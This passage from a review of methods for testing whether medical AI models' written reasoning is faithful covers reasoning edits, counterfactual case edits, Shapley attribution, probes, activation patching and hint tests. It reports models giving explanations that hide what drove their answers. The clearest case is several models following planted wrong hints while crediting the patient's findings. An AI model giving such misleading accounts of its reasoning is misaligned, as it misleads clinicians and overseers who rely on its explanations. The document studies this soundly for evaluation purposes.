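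Changing a number in the chain had little effect on most models' answers, but this was a weak edit. The program picks the number at random, so it could change a laboratory value or just the "2" in "Step 2". A model whose answer stays the same may still be using its chain.

Xu and colleagues also asked the nine general and medical open-weight models for an answer without a chain. The median model was 0.4 points less accurate with a chain. The accuracy of the strongest models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and Med42-8B, changed by at most one point, so they evidently did not need a chain to reach their usual accuracy on exam questions. But Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1 points when it wrote a chain, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7. Unless these losses came from how the models format their answers, the chains were changing answers for the worse.

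### Changing one finding in the model's own reasoning

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, made more targeted edits. Their method, CoT-Mediate, changes one clinical detail in a model's reasoning so that the text implies a different answer. For example, one model wrote "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question was whether the heart is enlarged, changing "enlarged" to "normal" changes the implied answer from yes to no. If the model's answer also changes to no, it has followed its reasoning.

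They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two vision-language models for medicine, on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD, and based their main results on the roughly 500 per model that have a fixed set of answers, nearly all yes or no. GPT-4o-mini made the edits and stated what answer each edited text implies. With a for the original answer, a* for the implied answer and a′ for the model's answer after the edit, the score is

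mediation score = number of cases where a′ = a* / number of cases where a* ≠ a

Only edits that imply a new answer count in the denominator.

Bhowal and colleagues presented each edit to the model in two ways. In the first, they wrote a new prompt with the image, the question and the edited reasoning, labelled "Evidence", and told the model to base its answer only on that text. In the second, called prefix-forcing, they put the edited reasoning where the model's own reasoning would be and had the model write only the answer.

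| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the edit, presented as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Followed the edit, in place of its own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Changed answer after a mere paraphrase, in place of its own reasoning | 3.3% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-Med appears to mostly ignore its reasoning when the edited text is quoted back to it in a new prompt, but to mostly follow it under prefix-forcing. Prefix-forcing is closer to normal use because a model normally continues from its own text. When the new prompt introduced the edited reasoning as "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med still followed only 16.0% of the edits.

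Because the prompt presents the text as evidence, the model may also be changing its answers just to follow the prompt. Without the instruction to rely on the text, MedGemma changed 46.9% of its answers instead of 55.9%, so following that instruction explains part of its score. LLaVA-Med's rate hardly changed.

On a yes-or-no question, checking a′ against a* is the same as checking whether the answer changed. A model that answered at random would "follow" about half the edits. The paraphrases are therefore an essential control, and their low rates show that the models were responding to the changed clinical detail rather than just changing answers at random.

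How often the models followed an edit depended on which detail was changed. With prefix-forcing, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits to whether a finding was present, and MedGemma followed 74.3%. They followed 17.2% and 47.4% of edits that swapped left and right, although these figures come from only 29 and 38 cases. A radiologist who reads "left" in the reasoning has particular reason not to assume that the answer depends on it, because confusing the sides can lead to treatment of the wrong one.

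### Why the two studies point in different directions

Xu and colleagues made mostly random edits to long chains of reasoning, typically about 160 words. If an edit removes one of eight steps, the other seven may still support the diagnosis, and the exam question still contains all the evidence. The reasoning from LLaVA-Med and MedGemma was much shorter, averaging 10.7 and 29.5 words. Reasoning such as "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image" is practically the answer itself, so changing the finding leaves nothing in the text to support the original answer.

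Xu and colleagues also gave their models a chance to recover by letting them continue reasoning after the edit, whereas prefix-forcing requires an immediate answer. In VQA-RAD, the competing evidence is an image, which vision-language models may rely on less than text. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a gray rectangle while presenting the edited text as evidence, the share of changed answers rose by 2.4 percentage points in LLaVA-Med and 12.4 in MedGemma. The real image had therefore only slightly reduced how often the models changed their answers.

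Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows on school math problems that corrupting a model's written reasoning can lower accuracy far more when the edit touches the stated answer. Corrupting the last third of each chain of reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when that part included a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed this line first, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. In another test, Garcia left the steps correct and put a wrong answer line after them. Several models of about 7 billion parameters then got almost every problem wrong. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B about 1%.

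This fits both medical studies. Xu and colleagues removed the answer before testing and found little effect on accuracy. CoT-Mediate changes a sentence that often amounts to the answer, and finds a large effect. LLaVA-Med (about 7 billion parameters) and MedGemma (about 4 billion) are also in the size range where Garcia found that models readily copy a stated answer. Larger medical models might follow fewer of the edits.

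In one control, Bhowal and colleagues took the questions that counted towards the score and compared the answers the models gave from the image alone with those they gave when also given their original reasoning as evidence. The answers differed in only 10.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 18.0% for MedGemma. The original reasoning thus seldom changed the answer, much as Xu and colleagues found for exam questions. Both models can follow a text that contradicts their first answer, but their own reasoning rarely contradicts that answer.

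### Removing one step at a time from frontier models

Most of these models are small. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 larger or more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the leading models of early 2026. They deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and counted how often its answer changed.

On 486 MedQA questions, deleting a sentence from Claude Opus's written reasoning changed its answer less than 2% of the time. The figure was 24.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. This test could not be applied to 62% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses to medical questions because they were a single token, such as "B".

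Results from other fields did not hold in medicine. On math, sentiment and three other tasks, deleting a sentence of o4-mini's reasoning changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time, about three times as often as on MedQA. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that its medical reasoning was too concise to divide into many steps. However, they report MedQA accuracy of 100% for o4-mini and 42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is strange because the two models are broadly similar in strength. The medical results for individual models may therefore partly reflect problems in the test.

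A low rate of changed answers is also possible when a model does rely on its written reasoning, because the chain can contain more evidence than the answer needs. If any two of the catheterization, the mottled skin and an abnormal blood count are enough for the diagnosis, deleting one of them changes nothing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) raises this objection to the study by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed single steps from the medical reasoning of three commercial models. Only about 10% of the steps affected the answer, and removing a step helped about as often as it hurt.

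Basu and Chakraborty's results on artificial reviews suggest that such redundancy matters. Deleting a reasoning step changed Claude's answer 3% of the time when a review contained a single cue, and 35% of the time when it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The reasoning may similarly matter more for patients whose findings point to different diagnoses than for textbook cases, but the experiment did not test clinical cases.

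The commercial reasoning model o4-mini reasons in hidden text before it writes the steps that users see. The visible steps may therefore be an explanation written after the decision, and deleting them does not test whether the hidden reasoning drives the answer.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look inside the model for its answer before it has written one. The experiments of this kind described here all used general-purpose models and non-clinical tasks.

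One method is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's hidden state at one token. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies one at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. From training examples, the researchers calculate the average hidden state before a final "yes" and before a final "no":

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, they measure how closely the hidden state points in the direction of w. If this measurement predicts the final answer well, the model had information about its answer before it wrote any of the chain.

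*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares what probes reveal about a model's answer with what a reader could tell from the text so far. In the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the probe did much better than the text on MMLU, with a gap of 0.417, but hardly better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with a gap of 0.012. The model seems to reach its answer almost at once on questions that are easy for it and to need its reasoning for hard ones. If medical models behave the same way, benchmarks of familiar exam questions will make their written reasoning appear to influence their answers less than it would in difficult cases.

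In other cases, the decision appears late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Three quarters of the way through the model's reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of no more than 0.68, hardly better than a prediction from the text alone (0.631). At the end, the AUC was 0.976. But a probe at the end may be detecting information that the model has just written down, so a high score does not show that the stated reason existed beforehand.

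*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) applies a probe at the end of every sentence in the reasoning to tell whether the model has no guess yet, an intermediate guess or its final one. If the final guess appears partway through, the reasoning could be partly faithful, with early steps that helped produce the answer and later ones that only elaborate on it.

A probe shows that a model contains some information, but the model may not be using it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. Activation patching can test that. Researchers run the model twice, copy hidden states from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) takes a run with a chain and replaces the hidden states at the chain's tokens with states from a run without one. The effect is

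drop = max(0, log P(y | original run) − log P(y | patched run))

where y is a reference answer. A large drop means that the answer depended on what the model had computed at those tokens. As a control, the researchers patch an equal number of random tokens outside the chain.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patches in the other direction, copying a single hidden state from a chain into a run in which the model answers directly. On average, 17% of the states from Llama-3.1-8B and 28% of those from Qwen2.5-7B were enough to recover the answer. Xu and colleagues classed the same two models' chains on medical questions as largely decorative, but on these other tasks some chain tokens held information that could determine an answer.

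The information a model draws from its written reasoning may differ from what the words mean. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested a very small model on 32 arithmetic problems by patching, which means replacing some of a model's internal states with others. Patching in states from the reasoning chain moved the model towards the answers it gave with reasoning, while patching in random numbers did not. States from a different problem's chain had a weaker effect. Part of a chain's effect may therefore be a general push towards a certain way of answering that has little to do with the particular steps.

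In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) use unlearning, which changes a model's weights so that it loses the information in a reasoning step, then check whether the answer changes. If a step such as "cisplatin can damage hearing" is only deleted from the written reasoning, the model still knows the fact and may use it to answer. A changed answer after unlearning would suggest that the model relied on the fact, but it would not show whether the model took it from the written reasoning or from memory. Editing the written reasoning tests whether the model used the text. According to Dura and colleagues, this study and related work show that models often bypass their stated reasons.

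### What following an edited chain does not prove

When a model follows an edited chain of thought, this shows that the text can determine its answer. Before the edit, the chain and the image usually agree, so either could have produced the answer. For example, a model might answer from the image unless the text contradicts it, and then use the text instead. This model would follow every edit and score 100% on CoT-Mediate, even though its reasoning had no effect on its original answers.

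An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer depends on the written reasoning. Suppose a model detects the metal token that identifies a hospital with many pneumonia patients. Because of the token, it writes "There is consolidation in the right lower lobe", and it answers "pneumonia" based on that sentence. If a researcher changes the sentence to "There is no consolidation", the model answers "no pneumonia". The answer therefore depends on the reasoning, but the reasoning never mentions the token that led to both the sentence and the diagnosis. Models that predict from selected passages have the same problem.

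When a model doesn't follow an edit to its reasoning, the result is just as hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in a later step without mentioning the correction. A medical model might likewise ignore an inserted error because it has checked the error against the question. Barez and colleagues also warn that edited reasoning may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model's response to it reveals little about how it behaves in normal use.

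Editing a model's written reasoning tests only whether that reasoning affects the answer. To test whether the reasoning reflects the patient's findings, researchers have to change the case and see whether the reasoning and the answer change.

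## Whether the explanation names the findings that changed the answer

To test whether an explanation names the facts that led to a model's diagnosis, researchers can make counterfactual edits, which change or remove one fact in a case and keep the rest the same. A faithful explanation should mention all the facts that change the diagnosis when edited, and no others.

### Comparing effects with mentions

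Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this idea into a measure called causal concept faithfulness. A concept here is a piece of information in the question, such as the patient's age or vital signs. Its causal effect is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL( P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

Here x is the question, C is the concept, c′ is each of the other values C could have, and Y is the model's answer. KL measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are the same. If there are two possible answers and the probability of one falls from 75% to 37%, the effect is 0.32.

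The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in a question:

F(x) = correlation between CE(x, C) and EE(x, C)

A score near 1 means that the explanations mostly mention the concepts with large effects. A score of 0 means that whether a concept is mentioned is unrelated to the size of its effect, and a negative score means that the explanations tend to mention concepts with smaller effects.

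Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 MedQA questions that describe a patient. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question to remove them one at a time. Three models each answered every version 50 times, and a statistical model pooled the results across similar concepts and questions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The ranges in parentheses are 90% credible intervals, which probably contain the true scores. They are wide, so the scores are imprecise. All three models are also long out of date.

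One question describes a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asks for the best long-term management. Claude usually chose cognitive behavioral therapy. When the researchers removed the statement that she was alert and oriented, its most common answer became inpatient psychiatric therapy. None of its 50 explanations for the original question mentioned her mental status.

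| Concept | Effect on Claude's answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of fluids and meals | 0.10 | 96% |
| Age | 0.09 | 0% |
| Vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| Belief that she is fat | 0.07 | 100% |
| Collapse at practice | 0.05 | 84% |
| Fluids given in the ambulance | 0.05 | 0% |
| Anorexia | 0.04 | 100% |
| Gender | 0.03 | 0% |

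Claude's use of mental status may be medically reasonable, since an alert patient is less likely to need a psychiatric ward. But a doctor who read the explanations would conclude that the patient's vital signs mattered a lot and that her mental status didn't matter at all.

Claude's faithfulness score for this question was −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22. The ordinary correlation between the two columns is −0.33, but it rises to 0.21 without the row for mental status. That the explanation omitted one influential fact is therefore clearer evidence of unfaithfulness than the score is.

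The row for anorexia is harder to interpret. Every explanation cites anorexia, and it very likely matters to the treatment of an eating disorder, yet its measured effect is small. Matton and colleagues suggest that Claude could still infer anorexia from the patient's refusal to eat and her belief that she is fat. The effect may therefore be small only because the case contains the same information elsewhere.

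### Deleting the findings that the explanation cites

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked it again. The low rate of changed answers, 10% to 12%, therefore reflects the loss of a fact about the patient, although the researchers describe the test as removing a reasoning step.

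They also report that removals helped more often than they hurt, and take this as a sign that the cited steps did not drive the answers. But removals spoiled more answers than they corrected in all three models, as one would expect if the quotations contained useful evidence. On average, a removal corrected 31% of ChatGPT's wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones. Because ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, that amounts to about 2.5 answers corrected and 4.6 spoiled. The same calculation gives 2.0 and 9.5 for Claude, and 2.4 and 8.0 for Gemini.

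The researchers' example shows why so few answers changed. A six-month-old boy has "recurrent bacterial infections", light skin and silver hair, and the task is to name his immune disorder. When the researchers delete the quoted phrase, the next sentence still says that he "has already been hospitalized multiple times due to his bacterial infections". The deletion removes almost no information, so an unchanged answer does not show that the model ignored the infections. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

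Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model listed the key clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn and calculated

causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

On average, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, which Bolla and colleagues call the "correctness paradox". Of the categories they report, symptoms had the lowest pass rate (19.2%) and anatomical findings had the highest (31.8%).

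Both studies test only the facts that an explanation cites, so they can't detect when it leaves out an important one. Neither would have shown that Claude failed to mention the patient's mental status.

### Edits that change neither the chain nor the answer

Xu and colleagues changed facts in the questions instead of deleting them. Their main result comes from three kinds of edit: changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding ("reports" becomes "does not report"), and reversing a finding's severity ("acute" becomes "chronic"). They checked whether each of 11 open-weight models mentioned the new information in its new chain of thought and whether its answer changed.

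| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new information | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

They call the 72.9% the Chain-Decoupling Rate and use it as their main measure of whether the chain tracks the case. One example question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. After the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. The rate was 74.3% when a second language model judged the chains by meaning rather than by matching words.

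Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model that had taken full account of the edits would therefore usually have given the same answer, so the unchanged answers are not a fault in themselves.

The remaining complaint is that the chain does not mention the new information. This is an error if the chain repeats the old information, as in the mountain sickness example. But if a patient's age changes from 40 to 75 and the model's answer does not depend on age, a faithful explanation need not mention age. The Chain-Decoupling Rate counts both cases the same way, so it probably overstates how often the chains are unfaithful.

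The right-hand column of the table is more relevant because it covers the cases where the edit changed the answer. The chain mentioned the new information in only 15% of those cases (2.9 out of 19.5), compared with 9% of the cases where the answer stayed the same (7.6 out of 80.5). The correlation between mentioning an edit and changing the answer is about 0.07, so readers can learn very little from these chains about which edits mattered.

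However, some of the answers may have changed because of general instability. Across all the study's edits to questions and chains, those meant to be harmless changed answers about as often as those meant to matter.

### When several findings support the same diagnosis

Overlapping evidence can hide a model's use of the patient's findings, just as it can hide the model's use of its written steps. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of three findings: fever, crackles (crackling sounds in the lungs) and consolidation. One patient has all three and also mentions a recent trip, which the model ignores.

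Deleting any one of the three findings doesn't change the model's answer, because the other two are enough. By Bolla and colleagues' measure, an explanation that cites all three would score 0, although those are exactly the findings the model uses. An explanation that cites only the trip would also score 0.

Removing pairs of findings distinguishes these explanations. Without fever and crackles, only consolidation is left, and the model no longer diagnoses pneumonia. Removing fever and the trip does not change the diagnosis.

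| Fact | Answer changes if removed alone | Pairs including it whose removal changes the answer | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | no | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Crackles | no | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Consolidation | no | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Recent trip | no | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, extends this to every possible combination. For fact i out of n facts, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

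The sum covers every set S of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in the set, and v(S) is 1 if the model diagnoses pneumonia from those facts alone and 0 if not. This is the same as revealing the facts in every possible order and counting how often each one triggers the diagnosis. In the example, the trigger is always the second of the three findings to appear. Each finding is equally likely to be second, so each gets 1/3, and the trip gets 0.

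The result of single removals also depends on the patient. If another patient has only fever and consolidation, removing either one changes the diagnosis, so an explanation that cites both scores 100%. The explanation for the patient with more evidence scores lower, even though the model applied the same rule to both patients and both explanations describe it equally well.

The same problem occurs in other kinds of model. *TempShap* (2026) describes a forecasting model with two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one copy at a time accounted for only about half of what the two contributed together, because the other copy made up for the loss. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that removing single agents from a team fails in the same way if each agent has a duplicate.

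Exam questions contain a lot of overlapping evidence, which could account for many of the unchanged answers in the medical studies. Nobody knows how many, because Matton, Afolabi, Bolla and their colleagues all left tests that remove several findings at once to future work. Xu and colleagues found that deleting a whole sentence, which can remove several findings, changed 33% to 72% of answers, depending on the model. Their models were mostly smaller and less stable than the commercial ones, so the comparison is only suggestive.

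Shapley values also cannot always show which findings a model used. Suppose a model looks for consolidation in the report and checks for crackles only if it finds none. In a patient with both, the model never uses the crackles. But either finding is enough for the diagnosis, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as if the model always used both. To tell these two models apart, researchers would have to look at what happens inside them.

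### Why correct answers score lower

Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. That is possible, but distance from the decision threshold would produce the same result.

Suppose a model adds up evidence for a diagnosis on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a probability of 50%. The total is 4 (98%) in a clear case and 1 (73%) in a doubtful one. Both patients have a fever, which adds 1.5 to each total. Without the fever, the clear case falls to 2.5 (92%) and the answer stays the same, but the doubtful case falls to −0.5 (38%) and the answer changes. The fever contributed equally to both totals, but it counts toward the causal faithfulness score only in the doubtful case.

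Models are usually further from the threshold when they are right, so their correct answers should change less often. Two other results from Bolla and colleagues fit this account. The score rose with question difficulty and fell as a model's answers became more consistent across repeated runs (correlation −0.466).

Random variation would also make less certain answers look more faithful. When Bolla and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times, its answers sometimes varied. The table compares this variation with the effect of removing a cited concept.

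| Model | Runs that differ from the usual answer | Removals that change the answer | For correct answers | For incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% | 23% | 35% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% | 20% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 33% | 30% | 52% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% | 9% | 41% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% | 21% | 36% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% | 25% | 32% |

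OpenBioLLM's answers changed about as often when a question was rerun unchanged as when a cited concept was removed. If the removal experiment used the same random sampling as the repeated runs, the model's score of 28% could be almost entirely noise. Noise explains much less of MedGemma's score. The comparison is rough because it uses averages over all questions, but it shows that unstable answers can produce a high score, as can faithful explanations.

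Other studies also give reasons not to link faithfulness to accuracy in this way. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that more accurate models scored higher on a common measure of unfaithfulness, but argues that this does not mean their reasoning is less faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) used probabilities to measure how much a model's answer depends on earlier steps that its stated logic does not need. On math and multi-step reasoning questions, unfaithfulness had no consistent link to correctness and was higher when the model was less certain, whereas Bolla and colleagues' score suggests it is lower. The Liu and Bolla studies measure different things on different tasks, but the "correctness paradox" may well result from counting changed answers.

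### Cited concepts that the case never states

Bolla and colleagues illustrate their method with a newborn who has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. The mother took lithium and had an alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini correctly inferred DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can leave the parathyroid glands underdeveloped, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely finding. It cited five concepts: the abnormal facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism.

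The researchers report that removing the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism changed the answer, for a score of 3/5. But the printed case mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor hypoparathyroidism. The model inferred both, so there was nothing to remove from the patient's description. If the question stayed the same, the changed answers were random variation. If the researchers deleted something else, such as the answer option about parathyroid hormone, they measured something other than the role of the concept. The model's answer was unstable anyway, since one of three harmless rewordings also changed it.

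Inferred concepts such as diagnoses are often the most important part of a medical explanation, because they link the findings to the treatment. To test whether the model relied on a diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome, a researcher could remove all the findings that point to it. That would test whether those findings together affect the answer, but they might do so without the model inferring the syndrome.

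Another option is to add a sentence such as "Genetic testing has ruled out DiGeorge syndrome". If the answer changes, the model can use information about that diagnosis, but it may not have done so before the researcher mentioned it. A third option is to change "DiGeorge syndrome" in the model's written reasoning, which tests whether the answer depends on that text. A score that covers both inferred concepts and stated findings combines claims that need different tests.

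### What a sound test needs

**Probabilities.** A test should measure how far the model's probabilities move as well as whether its answer changes. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a shift from 49% to 51% counts as a changed answer while a shift from 1% to 49% does not. They inserted random words into questions and correlated the shift in probabilities with whether the explanation mentioned the word:

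shift = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P and Q are the model's probabilities for each answer y before and after the edit.

Their results with Llama 2, an older model, on general-knowledge tasks show that judging explanations only by changed answers can be misleading. On a set of commonsense questions, the largest version's explanations left out 24.1% of the words that changed its answer, its best result on the three tasks. But these explanations repeated much of the question, so they mentioned words whether or not the words mattered, and the correlation was only 0.083. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the explanations left out more of the influential words (29.3%), but the correlation was 0.411.

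When a model is nearly certain, even a large contribution changes the probability very little. In the earlier example, the fever lowered the log-odds by 1.5 in both cases, but it lowered the probability by 6 percentage points in the clear case and 35 in the doubtful one. It therefore makes sense to report log-odds as well as probabilities. For commercial models that do not provide probabilities, researchers can estimate them from repeated answers, as Matton and colleagues did.

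**Joint removals.** The anorexia case has nine concepts, so removing each concept and each pair would take 45 edited questions. Collecting 50 answers to each of these and to the original question would take 2,300 answers for one model and one case. Computing exact Shapley values would require all 512 combinations of concepts, or 25,600 answers, more than the 17,200 that Matton and colleagues collected from each model for their whole medical experiment. Clinicians could reduce the number of answers needed by grouping findings that carry the same information, such as the diagnosis of anorexia, the refusal of meals and the patient's belief that she is fat, so that each group is removed as a whole.

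**Realistic edits.** Removing a finding leaves it unknown rather than absent. If the temperature is deleted, a model may still answer as if the patient had a fever because other findings suggest one, whereas "temperature 36.8°C" is evidence against fever. Matton and colleagues therefore expect replacements to be less affected by overlapping evidence, but they used only removals on MedQA because they could not judge which new clinical values would be plausible.

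Replacements can easily produce impossible patients. Xu and colleagues' program changes the age of anyone between 18 and 60 to 5, 12, 75 or 85, so it could create a five-year-old mail carrier with a long smoking history. It also negates only the first matching phrase, so the rest of the case may still describe the symptom. Language models write more natural edits but also make mistakes. Matton and colleagues found errors in 10% of the 50 medical edits they checked. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that edits to medical text need stricter limits on what is plausible and on which way the edit should push the answer. In practice, a clinician would have to check the edits.

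**Repeated samples.** Suppose a model gives one of two answers 90% of the time. If a researcher asks it the same question twice, the answers will differ 18% of the time without any edit. A test should therefore include a control:

effect of the finding = change after the edit − change when the model gets the original question again

Even with 50 answers per version, the standard error is about 7 percentage points when the model is evenly split, so detecting small effects requires more answers or pooling across questions. Removing an uncited passage of similar length would be a useful second control, like masking random regions of an X-ray.

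A test that meets these conditions still needs to be checked on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) ran this check on several existing measures, including ones based on counterfactual edits and corrupted chains of thought. The measures often did no better than chance at scoring faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. For clinical tests, researchers could start with a model built to follow a known rule, such as making a diagnosis when any two of three findings are present. They could then check that an explanation citing all three findings scores higher than one citing the patient's recent trip, which the rule doesn't use.

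## Whether the explanation admits to hints and irrelevant cues

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by adding a cue that should not affect the answer, such as the line "Hint: the correct answer is B" after an exam question whose correct answer is A. If a model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Because the hint points to one particular option, its effect is easier to distinguish from random variation than the effect of deleting one of the patient's findings.

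The acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that mention the cue, counted only where the cue changed the answer:

acknowledgement rate = P(explanation mentions the cue | answer switched to the cued option)

The table gives invented counts for 200 questions with a wrong hint.

| | Explanation mentions the hint | Does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer switched to the hinted option | 15 | 45 | 60 |
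| Answer did not switch | 40 | 100 | 140 |

The acknowledgement rate is 15/60, or 25%. Dividing the same 15 explanations by all 200 questions gives 7.5%, and dividing all 55 mentions by 200 gives 27.5%. The 40 mentions in the second row could be sentences such as "The hint says B, but the findings point to A", which do not show what the model writes when it follows a hint. Medical studies differ in which of these rates they report.

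The test of whether an explanation admits to hints comes from research on general-purpose models, and Barez and colleagues summarize two of the main studies. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

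### Hints and option order in MedQA

Afolabi and colleagues added hints to the 100 MedQA questions from their deletion experiment and asked each model for two to four sentences of reasoning before its answer.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Explanations that mention the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
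| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Following a hint such as "the correct answer is B" can be reasonable, because the user might know the answer. But ChatGPT and Gemini explained the hinted wrong answer as if it came from the patient's findings.

Claude appears more open, but its mentions of the hint do not indicate whether it followed the hint. It mentioned the hint in 41 of the 80 cases where it chose the hinted option and in 10 of the 20 where it did not, about half in both groups. When the hint was correct, Claude's accuracy rose to 100% and none of its explanations mentioned the hint. Claude may tend to mention hints that conflict with the case.

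A program detected mentions of the hint by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint". It would miss "as stated above, the answer is B", so the zeros for ChatGPT and Gemini are lower bounds. It also discarded phrases such as "despite the hint", so when Claude did not follow the hint, it may have mentioned it more often than the count shows.

Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the test of option order. They showed each model three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. Gemini's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when B was wrong and fell by 7 when B was right, the opposite of the cue's expected effect. No explanation mentioned the position of the options, but the position hardly changed any answers, so there was nothing to acknowledge. Reporting only the missing mentions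 would have made these explanations look unfaithful.

### Seven kinds of hint

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint. These included an appeal to clinical guidelines, a suggestion from the user, a highlighted option, and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Each hint came in two versions that pointed to different options. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and people checked some of its judgments.

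The printed formula for faithfulness divides by all questions, as in the 7.5% above, so a model that never followed a hint would get the worst possible score, 0. The reported results instead divide by the number of answers that switched. By this measure, faithfulness was as high as 84% for QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that reasons at length, and between 20% and 30% for GPT-4o. On average, models acknowledged hints about their own earlier answers less than 10% of the time, but that rate is based on fewer cases because these hints rarely changed an answer.

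Ji and colleagues combine the acknowledgement rate with resistance to hints into a safety score, and plot it against accuracy without hints. Models on the 45° line have equal safety and accuracy. QwQ-32B came closest to this line, at 43.81°, but was the least accurate of the seven models (78.2%). GPT-4o was the most accurate (82.8%) but scored much lower on safety. Accuracy and safety had a correlation of −0.53 across the models, which the researchers describe as a trade-off.

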